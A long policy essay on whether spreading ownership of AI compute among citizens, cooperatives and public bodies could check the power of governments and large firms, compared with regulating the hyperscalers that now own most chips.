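# Spreading the ownership of AI compute as a lasting check on power

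## What compute is, who owns it, and what a lasting check would require

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The chips sit in data centres and cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and five American companies own most of them. Some people think this concentration is dangerous, because whoever controls the chips may come to control much of the work that people now do. They propose spreading ownership among citizens, cooperatives, public bodies and many countries, so that any ruler or firm would need the owners' consent. Others would leave ownership as it is and regulate the owners. Spreading ownership raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether it gives the new owners leverage, meaning the ability to harm a ruler or firm by withholding something it cannot easily replace or seize, and whether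 ownership stays spread out.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does simple arithmetic on a very large number of values at once. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, Google designs its own (the TPU), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 at $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry. At full load, one chip uses roughly 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips.

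Companies use the chips mainly for training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using data or scored attempts. For example, a photo app can find every picture of a dog because someone first ran a huge number of labelled pictures through a model and adjusted its weights after each mistake. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. It happens whenever someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, but much of it is less visible, such as when Google and Meta use AI chips to rank posts and choose advertisements.

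The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers measure a training run by the total FLOP it uses and a chip by the FLOP it can do per second.

Since chips differ so much in speed, counting them tells one little. Epoch therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, by a method that it sets out in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*:

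H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

8-bit operations are calculations on low-precision numbers, which AI developers now use widely. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The conversion uses theoretical speeds, and it suits training better than inference, where memory and the links between chips matter more. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) compares the chips sold up to mid-2026 with those sold up to mid-2025 and finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's newest families, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, supplied about 73% of that inference capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за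 год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian-language site ixbt.com. The inference index is calculated, and when Epoch checked it on one real model, a leading Blackwell system delivered about half the predicted throughput. Even so, anyone who hopes to build a check out of older or cheaper chips may own a smaller share of the world's capacity to run models than a count in H100-equivalents suggests.

### Who owns the stock

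Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud services and data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, and that almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

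Holdings drop quickly after the largest owners. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and Elon Musk's xAI had about 550,000. Most of the companies that build the best-known models own very little compute; OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of what they use.

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from financial data, using the steps described in its *Methodology*. It first estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the company's revenue and average prices. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers bring in around half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides among them. Bloomberg's analysts, for instance, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, or about 21% of its data-centre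 revenue. Epoch then compares these shares with what each company says it spends on equipment and buildings, which moved Meta's share from about 11% to about 13%. It also allows for the discount that gets big buyers about 3% to 6% more chips per dollar. It counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as theirs. Finally, it runs the calculation many times with varied inputs and reports the median.

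The five hyperscalers own only around 60% of Nvidia compute. Their share of all AI compute is higher, largely because Google and Amazon design their own chips and sold almost none of them to others through 2025.

The gaps in the estimate are of different kinds, and some matter more than others for the question of dispersal:

- The count covers data-centre chips from five designers. It leaves out the graphics cards in home computers, which some schemes for shared computing would use.
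- Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to "other" owners whom Epoch cannot fully break down. Smaller rental companies may hold most of it. If ownership were already spreading, this is where one would expect to see it first, and it is where the data are thinnest.
- Smugglers took somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Epoch's median, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute.
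- Chips sold are not yet chips running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and perhaps 12 million if it takes two, by the reckoning in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

An earlier post by Epoch AI put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both estimates show a rise, but they use the same dataset, so one hardly confirms the other. There is also slight evidence of a shift away from the five, as Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers outside that group. The safest reading is that the five companies own around 70%, and that their share grew between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

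Epoch's series on owners stops there, so any later evidence is indirect. The same five companies spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Their share of compute can't be calculated from that figure, because it includes buildings and, at Amazon, warehouses, and because other buyers have also been spending heavily. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them that quarter, double the quarter before. Google doesn't keep all of these. Epoch expected Anthropic to end up with 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026, which would shift some ownership from a hyperscaler to another very large company.

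### Four things that "ownership" runs together

Epoch AI says it assigns ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria. Its *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company that rents it out, and credits some jointly owned data centres to a single firm. This is reasonable for tracking an industry but too coarse for judging a check on power, because "owner" covers at least four separate positions: title (legal ownership of the machine), custody (physical possession), operational control (the power to decide what it runs, or to stop it) and the right to the income it earns.

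Suppose a cooperative of 400 members buys a server with eight AI chips. At the H100's launch price, the chips alone cost $272,000, or $680 per member. The cooperative has nowhere to put a machine that hot and loud, so it pays a cloud firm to house it.

The members have title, so they can sell the server, pledge it to a bank, or sue if somebody takes it, but title doesn't let them shut it down immediately. The cloud firm has custody, so its technician can pull the cable, and a police officer who wants the machine will go to the firm and may never speak to a member. Operational control belongs to whoever has the administrator's credentials, and the hosting contract decides who that is. The contract may leave the credentials with the cooperative, or it may let the cloud firm put the server into a common pool and rent it to customers, in which case the members might not know whose model is on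 their chips. The right to that rent is separate from title, custody and control, so the cooperative could sell the next three years of it to an investor and still own the server.

Suppose the government hires the cloud firm to run a surveillance model, and the members vote to stop it. If the firm holds the credentials, the members can only turn to lawyers. If the members hold them, they can halt the job within minutes, but perhaps only briefly. The firm still has the machine in its building, and someone with physical possession can usually wipe a machine and restart it under new credentials. Only hardware that could not start without a key held by the members would prevent this.

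The industry already splits these positions among different companies. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the capacity. OpenAI gets part of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers, but it has no operational control over those machines. Anthropic has agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to its competitor xAI. Income is especially easy to separate from control. Anyone whose pension fund holds Microsoft shares gets a tiny part of the earnings from AI chips but has almost no say in what those chips run. A plan that gave every citizen a share in a data centre could spread the income very widely without changing who controls the data centre.

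### Why people want a new check, and how to test one

Rulers have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and people who could withhold those things could bargain. In the essay series The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI may end this bargaining power. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of states that are rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse institutions. If AI systems can do most of the work, they reason, power will depend on land, capital, resources and control over AI, and the powerful will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. Their best historical example comes from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small chariot-riding elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and both power and wealth then spread out. Drago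 and Laine grant that incentives don't settle everything, because cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, and they expect the change to come gradually, with robotics as the bottleneck. Their argument also assumes that rulers will stop depending on human workers and soldiers; if they don't, people will keep their old leverage.

Advocates of dispersed compute want chips to do for citizens what iron did. The comparison has a weak point. An iron sword needed an arm to swing it, and the arm belonged to someone who could desert. A chip works just as well for whoever takes it. So it is not enough to show that many people hold compute, and four further questions decide whether their holding checks anyone:

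1. Can the holder stop or redirect the machine?
2. Would stopping it hurt the ruler?
3. Can the ruler replace or seize it?
4. Does the holder's share survive the next generation of hardware?

The "ruler" may be a government or a firm. Questions 1 to 3 concern leverage, and question 4 concerns whether the leverage lasts.

The cooperative's server shows how demanding these questions are. Legal title does not satisfy question 1, because the members also need operational control that the firm with custody cannot override. They fail question 2 because eight H100s are a negligible part of a stock of 20 million, so they would have to act together with a great many other holders. The chips' use also matters. Stopping chips that rank advertisements costs an advertising company money but does not affect a government.

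The answer to Question 3 depends on the market. If dispersed holders withheld 1% of all the compute sold by the end of 2025, they would be withholding 200,000 H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped that much in TPUs alone about every nine days in the third quarter of 2026. But the leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, so a ruler who needed replacements would be bidding against them, and withholding compute would hurt more during a shortage than during a glut. Seizing the machines may be cheaper than buying replacements, particularly where thousands of small owners keep them with the same few hosts.

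Question 4 is hard even for a holder who does well on the others, because the world's stock of compute is growing so fast. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. A group of citizens who began that year with 3% of the stock and bought nothing would have finished it with 1%. To keep their 3%, they would have had to buy twice as much compute during the year as they owned at the start.

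## The case for putting compute in many hands

People who want to spread compute agree that leaving it with the companies that have it now is dangerous, but they agree on little else. Some would give every citizen a claim on it. Others want a powerful chip in every home, cooperatives that buy servers, or public bodies that lend machines to researchers. Under several plans that sound like ownership, the companies that own, house and run the machines today would continue to do so.

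### From cash to shutdown switches

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Epoch AI researchers Trammell and Ho (2026) ask what a state might do if artificial general intelligence (AGI) produced enormous wealth but left many people unable to earn a living. Their definition of AGI includes capable robots. They set aside how the state would raise the money and rank the main ways of sharing it by how much control each gives citizens over capital, meaning the firms, buildings and machines that produce the income.

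| Scheme | What citizens receive | How they can influence the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | They can't |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | They vote for politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state holds | The state votes the shares, even if the firm moves abroad |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote the shares, if the shares carry votes |
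| Universal basic capital with shutdown switches | Title to particular equipment | They can redirect it, stop it or destroy it |

The order is not strict, since Trammell and Ho note that a democratic state fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than millions of small shareholders acting separately. The biggest jump in control comes at the bottom of the table, with the shutdown switches. Under every other scheme, the firm owns its machines and decides what they run, because a shareholder owns part of a company and not any particular server. Only the switches would give citizens operational control, and Trammell and Ho leave open who would have custody of them. They admit that the idea might sound cartoonish, and use it mainly to show how far "tangible control" could go.

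The argument for spreading ownership of compute starts from a worry that basic income depends on the state continuing to pay people whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because educating workers had become worthwhile, and literate workers living close together in cities could organise strikes. If robots did the work, giving people switches to turn off some of the capital would let them withhold it as strikers now withhold labour.

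The state could hand out cash instead of capital, and people who wanted the security could use a basic income to buy voting shares or a family farm. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why people might not get enough security that way. People who are used to living on wages may save too little. The state may be able to provide the security more cheaply, for instance by fitting switches to equipment faster than millions of small shareholders could demand them. And concentrated control may harm everybody, including people who would never have thought of buying a share. This last reason borrows from the American Founders, who argued that widespread gun ownership protected both gun owners and their neighbours.

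For compute, the argument about neighbours is the most important of these. If my owning compute protects you, you have a reason to let me pay for it, so a free market will supply less dispersal than people collectively want. The argument about cheapness partly counts against dispersal. Trammell and Ho note that managing money for small owners could be a natural monopoly. A single state fund would then do it best, but that would leave one holder instead of many.

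They also say the original worry may be "too fatalistic". Every developed country pays large sums to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour has little economic value. Taxpayers sustain this by funding the courts that punish anyone who cheats. But by the same reasoning, a society could rely on rich robot owners to keep giving money away, each because the others expected it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes that. Today's pensions are also only partial evidence, because the countries that pay them still depend on millions of people who work, vote and can strike, many of whom expect to draw a pension themselves.

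### A slice of compute for everyone

In May 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested on the *All-In* podcast that everybody might get a slice of the compute behind a future model, "GPT-7", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research (Business Insider, *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*). He called this "universal basic compute". According to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he added that recipients would "own part of" the productivity. He was thinking aloud, and TechSpot noted that he never went into detail. According to The Asia Business Daily, he made the suggestion because he worried that if AI became scarce and expensive, people who were already rich would get most of it.

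Altman described a claim on output. OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute, so the cloud companies would still own and hold the hardware, and OpenAI would still decide which model ran and under what rules. The recipient would choose what to ask the model, but might not keep even that choice for long. Someone behind on the rent would probably sell their slice, most likely to a firm that already uses a lot of compute. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling as an option for universal basic capital, whereas Altman presented resale as an attraction.

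By 2026 Altman had turned towards collective ownership. He had earlier raised $60 million, including $14 million of his own, for an experiment that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. People who received the larger payments spent more, mostly on food, housing and transport, but there was limited evidence that their health improved. On 30 April 2026 he said that he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as he once had, and that the next phase would need "a collective alignment around shared gains". Earlier that month OpenAI had proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Such a fund would move Altman's idea back towards the middle of Trammell and Ho's table. Citizens would no longer choose what to run on their slice of compute, though the state might gain a shareholder's vote on their behalf.

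In *The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power*, the legal scholar Zhu (2023) had already proposed a more specific entitlement, under which everyone in the world would get a fixed amount of free computing power for AI research and development only. It would come with up-to-date models, data sets and benchmarks, and an interface simple enough for a child or an old person to use on a phone. Zhu wants to teach people to use and shape AI, and he compares the allowance to the room of one's own that Virginia Woolf thought a writer needed. He also claims that free computing power has two advantages over basic income, because it would not cause inflation and would benefit only people who use it.

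Zhu says openly that the big cloud platforms would supply the machines and be the "backbone" of the scheme, and he tells them that it could lead users to their paid products. The platforms would therefore keep title, custody and operational control, and gain customers. The scheme might well spread skill, but it would be a weak check on the platforms because they could reduce the allowance whenever it became inconvenient.

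In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Konwinski describes a recent policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade some of its model's answers if a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski is less bothered by the policy than by the company's assumption that it was entitled to impose it. Someone running a model on their own machine would not have depended on Anthropic to reverse the policy.

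### A chip in every home

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine hope for "a GPU in every home" (a GPU is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells), much as computers went from machines hardly anyone could afford to phones that nearly everyone carries. They argue that computers would have kept strengthening large companies and bureaucracies if mainframes had remained the only kind, and that personal computers gave other people a chance to compete. Of the plans discussed here, a home AI machine would be the simplest way to give a household title, custody and operational control together.

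Drago and Laine acknowledge that the obstacle is cost. Powerful chips are expensive, and data centres use them more efficiently than individuals can. A chip has to read through a model's weights to produce text, and a data centre makes each answer cheap by spreading that work over many customers' requests at once. A home machine does the same work for one person and sits idle when they aren't using it. Until prices fall, Drago and Laine would rely on better tools for building small clusters and on confidential computing, which is hardware that lets customers run work in somebody else's data centre without the owner being able to read it. Confidential computing protects customers' privacy but doesn't give them custody of the compute, because the data centre can still cut off their access.

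People who own a chip at home also need a model worth running on it, so Drago and Laine support open weights, which anyone with enough compute can download and use. They worry about a period when an AI system that can do a skilled job costs, say, $20,000 a year, a low price for an employer but far too high for most individuals. Open models would put downward pressure on such prices. Drago and Laine also want small firms to be able to adapt models to their own knowledge and keep control of their data. They hope that decentralised training, in which several owners' machines train one model over the internet, will let groups outside the big companies make new models.

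All this is partly a way to buy time. Drago and Laine argue that while people working with AI can still compete with AI working alone, more of them can build up skills, savings and a share of the new economy. They expect people to live from what they own and from AI agents that act for them later, when few people's work is worth much. There now seems to be less time than when they wrote. Using measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, they estimated that it would take almost seven years for AI to reliably do software tasks that take a person a month. The length of task that AI could manage was then doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months by METR's stricter measure, which would shorten the wait to roughly four years. Drago and Laine don't claim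 that their programme would work forever, and they expect inequality to grow even if it succeeds.

Drago and Laine object most firmly to several well-known responses to AI's dangers that would put one authority in charge, from a global regulator that could forbid training runs to a single American government project. They expect a frightened public to accept such an authority after an AI disaster, and they doubt that it would ever give its powers back. Their main example is the Soviet Union, where a dictatorship that was supposed to be temporary became Stalin's. So they want governments to pay for defences against catastrophe, such as screening DNA orders and monitoring sewage for new pathogens, partly to remove the excuse for centralising. In an August 2026 interview covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, Altman similarly warned that alarm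 about AI escaping human control could itself leave AI in the hands of a few companies or people.

The Soviet case is good evidence that emergency powers can outlast the emergency. It is much weaker evidence that scattered property would have stopped Stalin. Land was spread among millions of peasants, and many rioted or slaughtered their livestock rather than give up their fields, but he took the land by force and deportation.

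### How a compute cooperative would work

People who can't afford a machine each could buy one together. The 400 members in the earlier example, who put in $680 each for the chips in an eight-chip server, would need more money for the rest of the server, for electricity and hosting, and eventually for new chips. In an ordinary company, votes and profits depend on how many shares each person owns. Cooperatives mostly give each member one vote and return any surplus to members according to how much they used the business. These rules go back to a shop that weavers and other workers opened in Rochdale, England, in 1844. If the members rented out their spare hours and had a surplus of $40,000 in a year, someone responsible for 2% of the members' own use would get $800, whether they had invested $680 or ten times as much.

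The members would vote on who could join, how to share busy hours, which customers to turn away and when to replace the chips. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, judges such arrangements by principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. Their users had managed them successfully, some for centuries. One principle is that people bound by the rules can help change them. Another is that what members take out is related to what they put in. If a compute cooperative ignored the second principle, its server would soon be overcrowded and it would have no money to replace it.

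A cooperative is most likely to lose operational control of its machines when someone else hosts them. The University of Pittsburgh's *Join our Community-Owned Infrastructure Effort* shows one way to handle this. Researchers buy and own servers that the university keeps in its clusters, and they get priority on capacity in proportion to what they invested. Idle time goes into a common pool, but an owner's job displaces other users' jobs when the owner needs the machine back. This priority lasts only as long as the host runs the queue that way. A university will probably keep doing so, but a host under pressure from the police is less likely to.

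A small project called co/core avoids the hosting problem because members keep their own computers. Owners of Macs run AI models for one another. Belshaw explains in *An AI (compute) cooperative* that the rule is "one unit in, one unit out", with a shared pot that goes back to members. A member who lends processing time earns credits, each worth roughly one token, the small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes. Silicon Florist's *Another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of cocore* (2026) adds that the project has a treasury, Rochdale-style dividends and a weekly refresh of credits. Co/core keeps a signed public record of every job and uses an open standard, so members who dislike its exchange could set up another with different rules. Each Mac's owner keeps title, custody and operational control. But a network of Macs is a very small part of the world's compute,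 and according to Silicon Florist it isn't yet clear whether co/core is a business.

Other examples are scarce. The Living Library's *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI* counts only a handful of AI cooperatives, most of them large farming cooperatives that use AI in their daily work, which is different from owning the chips. The closest precedent is GAD eG, a German cooperative data centre. Merk concludes from GAD's history, in *Cooperative Data Centers*, that members will found such a cooperative when it saves them money, shares a risk or brings legal or financial advantages, and when they already trust cooperatives. As costs rise and the market consolidates, such a cooperative may move towards demutualisation, the conversion of a member-owned business into one that investors own. Members can give up ownership voluntarily by voting to sell, and many would be right to if they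 joined to save money and another host had become cheaper.

Supporters often point to electricity as a precedent. The newsletter lesaker proposes that rural Americans build AI infrastructure on the model of their 890 electric cooperatives, which by its count serve 42 million people and own about 42% of the country's distribution lines. These cooperatives show that member-owned organizations can run heavy infrastructure for a long time. But power lines last for decades and households can't easily switch to another set, while a cooperative with three-year-old chips has to compete with every cloud company on the internet. Cooperatives also have less capital. The newsletter puts the total assets of the electric cooperatives at $213 billion, less than the five hyperscalers invested in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

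### Public compute for research

Public bodies can raise more money than a group of friends can. Public compute is capacity that a public body owns or funds for research or public use. In the United States, the main argument for it has been scientific. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) argue that universities can't charge enough to buy their own chips, because anyone can use the knowledge they produce. China and the European Union run larger programmes, which also serve industrial and strategic aims.

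The best-known American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot led by the National Science Foundation with 26 companies and non-profit organisations. It combines time on government supercomputers with donated cloud credits and other resources from firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The government and the firms each keep title to and custody of their own machines. Researchers apply for a share, and officials decide who is eligible and how much each receives. Garrido-Merchán calls NAIRR a "quasi-commons" because it has an advisory structure but its users don't govern it. This limits users' leverage, since a researcher who disapproved of some use of a NAIRR machine could give up their own hours but could not stop anyone else from using theirs.

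New York's Empire AI is an independent consortium that gives the state's leading universities access to powerful computers for AI research. Nagar and Eaves found few public details about it in August 2025. California's CalCompute is still a plan. A state law, SB-53, provides for a 14-member consortium within the Government Operations Agency to design it, but in May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said that the consortium could not form until the Legislature funded it. The consortium's report must cover the system's cost, possible funding sources, governance and who may use it, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research*. The report is due by 1 January 2027, and in August 2026 the official listing, the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed nothing filed. California has yet to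 decide who would have title, custody and control.

Only NAIRR has a published size. Nagar and Eaves calculated in 2025 that it provided about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion operations a second, roughly what 5,000 H100 chips can do. At a maximum of 700 watts each, those chips would draw about 3.5 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) puts xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Even with a generous allowance for NAIRR's cooling and other equipment, this one company's site uses more than a hundred times as much power as the best-known American scheme for the whole research community. The gap in computation is probably wider, since newer chips do more work per watt. NAIRR may have grown since 2025, but only enormous growth would change the comparison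 much.

Konwinski wants something much bigger, a research commons with "frontier-scale compute" paid for by governments, philanthropists and willing companies. He concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest AI companies, but hopes that having fewer resources will push researchers towards ideas those companies overlook. That is a good case for independent science, and it may be enough for him. Independent researchers can expose a dangerous model or find a cheaper way to build one, but they can't withhold compute that anyone powerful depends on. And if the government is the power that needs checking, the compute it owns makes it stronger.

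### Many holders are harder to capture than one

Most of these advocates share one argument, and it is their best. If one body controls the compute, a ruler or firm that wants it has to capture only that body, whereas many independent holders would each have to be won over, bought or broken. Drago and Laine use this argument against every plan for a central AI authority. They quote PauseAI, which favours such an authority but warns that centralising could create "a single point of failure". Konwinski finds the same suspicion of concentrated power in democracy and in open science. Garrido-Merchán draws on Ostrom, who argued that several overlapping centres of authority can manage a complicated resource better than one. But one of Ostrom's conditions for success is that outside governments leave users free to organise, so her studies of fisheries and pastures offer little evidence about holding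 out against a government that denies them that freedom.

A made-up example shows how much protection spreading compute can give. Suppose ten owners hold equal shares of a country's compute, and an autocrat has an even chance of getting any one of them to comply. If he needs at least eight of them, and each gives in or resists independently, he succeeds about 5% of the time, compared with half the time against a single owner. Now suppose the owners keep their machines with two hosting firms, five each, and he pressures the hosts instead. He needs both, and if each is as likely to give in as an owner, his chance rises to 25%. If all ten use one host, it is 50%, the same as with a single owner. Altman's slices and Zhu's allowances would leave the autocrat in much the same position, even if millions of people held them, because a few companies would still run the machines.

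But the autocrat may not need eight shares. If two are enough to run his police and surveillance, he has about a 99% chance of finding two owners among the ten who will give in, so he is better off facing ten owners than one. Dispersal protects people from a ruler who needs most of a country's compute, but it can help one who needs only a little, because he can try other owners when some refuse.

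## The case for governing the owners instead

The alternative to moving the chips is to leave them in large data centres, where they run most cheaply, and limit what the owners may do with them. Some lawyers would regulate the owners the way railways are regulated, and Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public half the shares in these companies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks companies like his can spread the benefits themselves.

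The best argument for governing the owners is that a law could bind the companies that own most of the world's compute as soon as it took effect, and would protect people who could never afford a chip. Buying a tenth of the compute sold by the end of 2025 would have cost about $68 billion at the H100's launch price, excluding buildings and electricity. Newer chips provide more compute per dollar, so the actual cost might have been lower, but the buyers would have had to keep spending to hold their share.

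### Regulating data centres like railways

*Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) argues that parts of the AI industry resemble public utilities because other businesses can't do without them, they cost a great deal to build, and they get cheaper with scale. American law has often governed such industries with rules set in advance. Antitrust cases start only after a company has done harm, and they can take years to deal with one abuse.

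These lawyers worry most about favouritism. A cloud company that also sells AI models has a reason to keep its best chips for itself. Ramzanali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, says cloud companies already put firms they have invested in ahead of start-ups. He compares them to the railways, which once carried 90% of America's coal and whose prices the states and Congress eventually regulated.

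A non-discrimination rule would make a cloud company serve everyone, including its own model business, on the same published terms. The rule alone would be easy to get around. If an hour on a chip costs the company $3 to provide and it charges everyone $10, a rival developer loses the extra $7, but when the company's own developers pay it, the money stays within the company. So the rule may also need a price cap, and a regulator who knows what an hour on a chip costs to provide.

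Structural separation avoids that problem by forbidding a cloud company from owning a model business. Google, for example, would have to give up either its cloud or its Gemini models. Sitaraman and Narechania like this rule partly because it is easy to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. Separation would probably reduce efficiency somewhat, since Google designs its chips and its models in the same company.

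They also want interconnection, so that a developer could train a model on one cloud and run it on another. Their precedent is the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change phone companies. Fees for moving data out and multiyear contracts now make it expensive to leave a cloud provider.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the longer article behind the brief, argues that the structure of the AI industry doesn't change quickly, even though its products do. This is its response to the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate. The evidence since then supports the argument for compute, where the five largest owners have increased their share.

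The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, would extend the idea to models. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends "Net Neutrality for AI"*, Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan want Congress to stop companies that sell access to their models from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in access, speed, cost or quality. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up with an AI coding tool. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to its Claude model after reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up. A neutrality rule might have prevented this, or Anthropic might have argued that a customer about to join its biggest rival isn't similar to other customers, and a regulator or court would have had to decide.

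These rules protect customers from companies but do much less to protect anyone from the government. A duty to serve every customer could even help a government that people have reason to fear. If the police wanted to rent chips for a surveillance model, a cloud company that objected might no longer be free to refuse. Legislators could write an exception for such cases, but the government would have a large say in its wording.

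### Half the shares

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would go further and make the public an owner. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would require any company with $200 million or more in annual AI sales to pay a one-time 50% tax, in its own shares, to a public fund. AI sales include data centres and computing infrastructure, so the bill covers the owners of compute as well as the companies that make models. *An End to AI Competition?*, American Action Forum's critique of the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the fund, which would then own half of the 200. The tax applies to every class of share, so a founder who had 60% of the votes through special shares would drop to 30%.

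A commission of seven would vote the fund's shares. The President would nominate its members from a list Congress supplied, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would also send representatives to each company's board, where they would have to promote aims such as worker welfare and public safety even at the company's expense. With half the votes, the fund could block anything that needed a majority. To pass a measure, it would need another shareholder to agree or enough others not to vote.

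Sanders would give companies with both AI and other businesses 90 days to separate them. This split differs from the one Sitaraman and Narechania propose. Google's AI data centres and its Gemini models could apparently stay in one company, which would still have a reason to favour its own models over those of its customers.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people, so these payments would leave almost nothing for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wants the fund to support. The $7 trillion figure is uncertain. Anthropic was recently worth $965 billion, according to Newsday (2026), so it would contribute less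 than $500 billion. Much of the rest would have to come from the AI businesses of larger companies, which have no market price of their own until the companies split.

It is also unclear where the cash for the payments would come from. Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic don't make a profit. Sanders correctly replied that the public couldn't lose money on shares it had received for nothing, but companies without profits rarely pay dividends. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year to raise the money, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and its power to block decisions would shrink. If the bill fixes the stake at 50%, as American Action Forum reads it, the payments might have to wait for profits.

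Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, and it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). In August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still showed it in committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The broader idea has more support. Sam Altman told Sanders that he agreed the public should have equity in AI companies, though not half, and President Trump has also talked of a public stake.

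Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, thinks that under the bill "control will be maintained by the tech oligarchs" and the government will gain a conflict of interest in regulating them (quoted in Boulard (2026), *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership*). American Action Forum instead fears government control. It expects the government's directors to sway whole boards and steer competing companies towards the same decisions, even though the bill forbids the commission to coordinate them.

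Schneier is right about daily operations, because the commission would have votes but no control over them. But he underrates how much half the votes and a board seat can change over a few years, particularly for founders who now answer to nobody.

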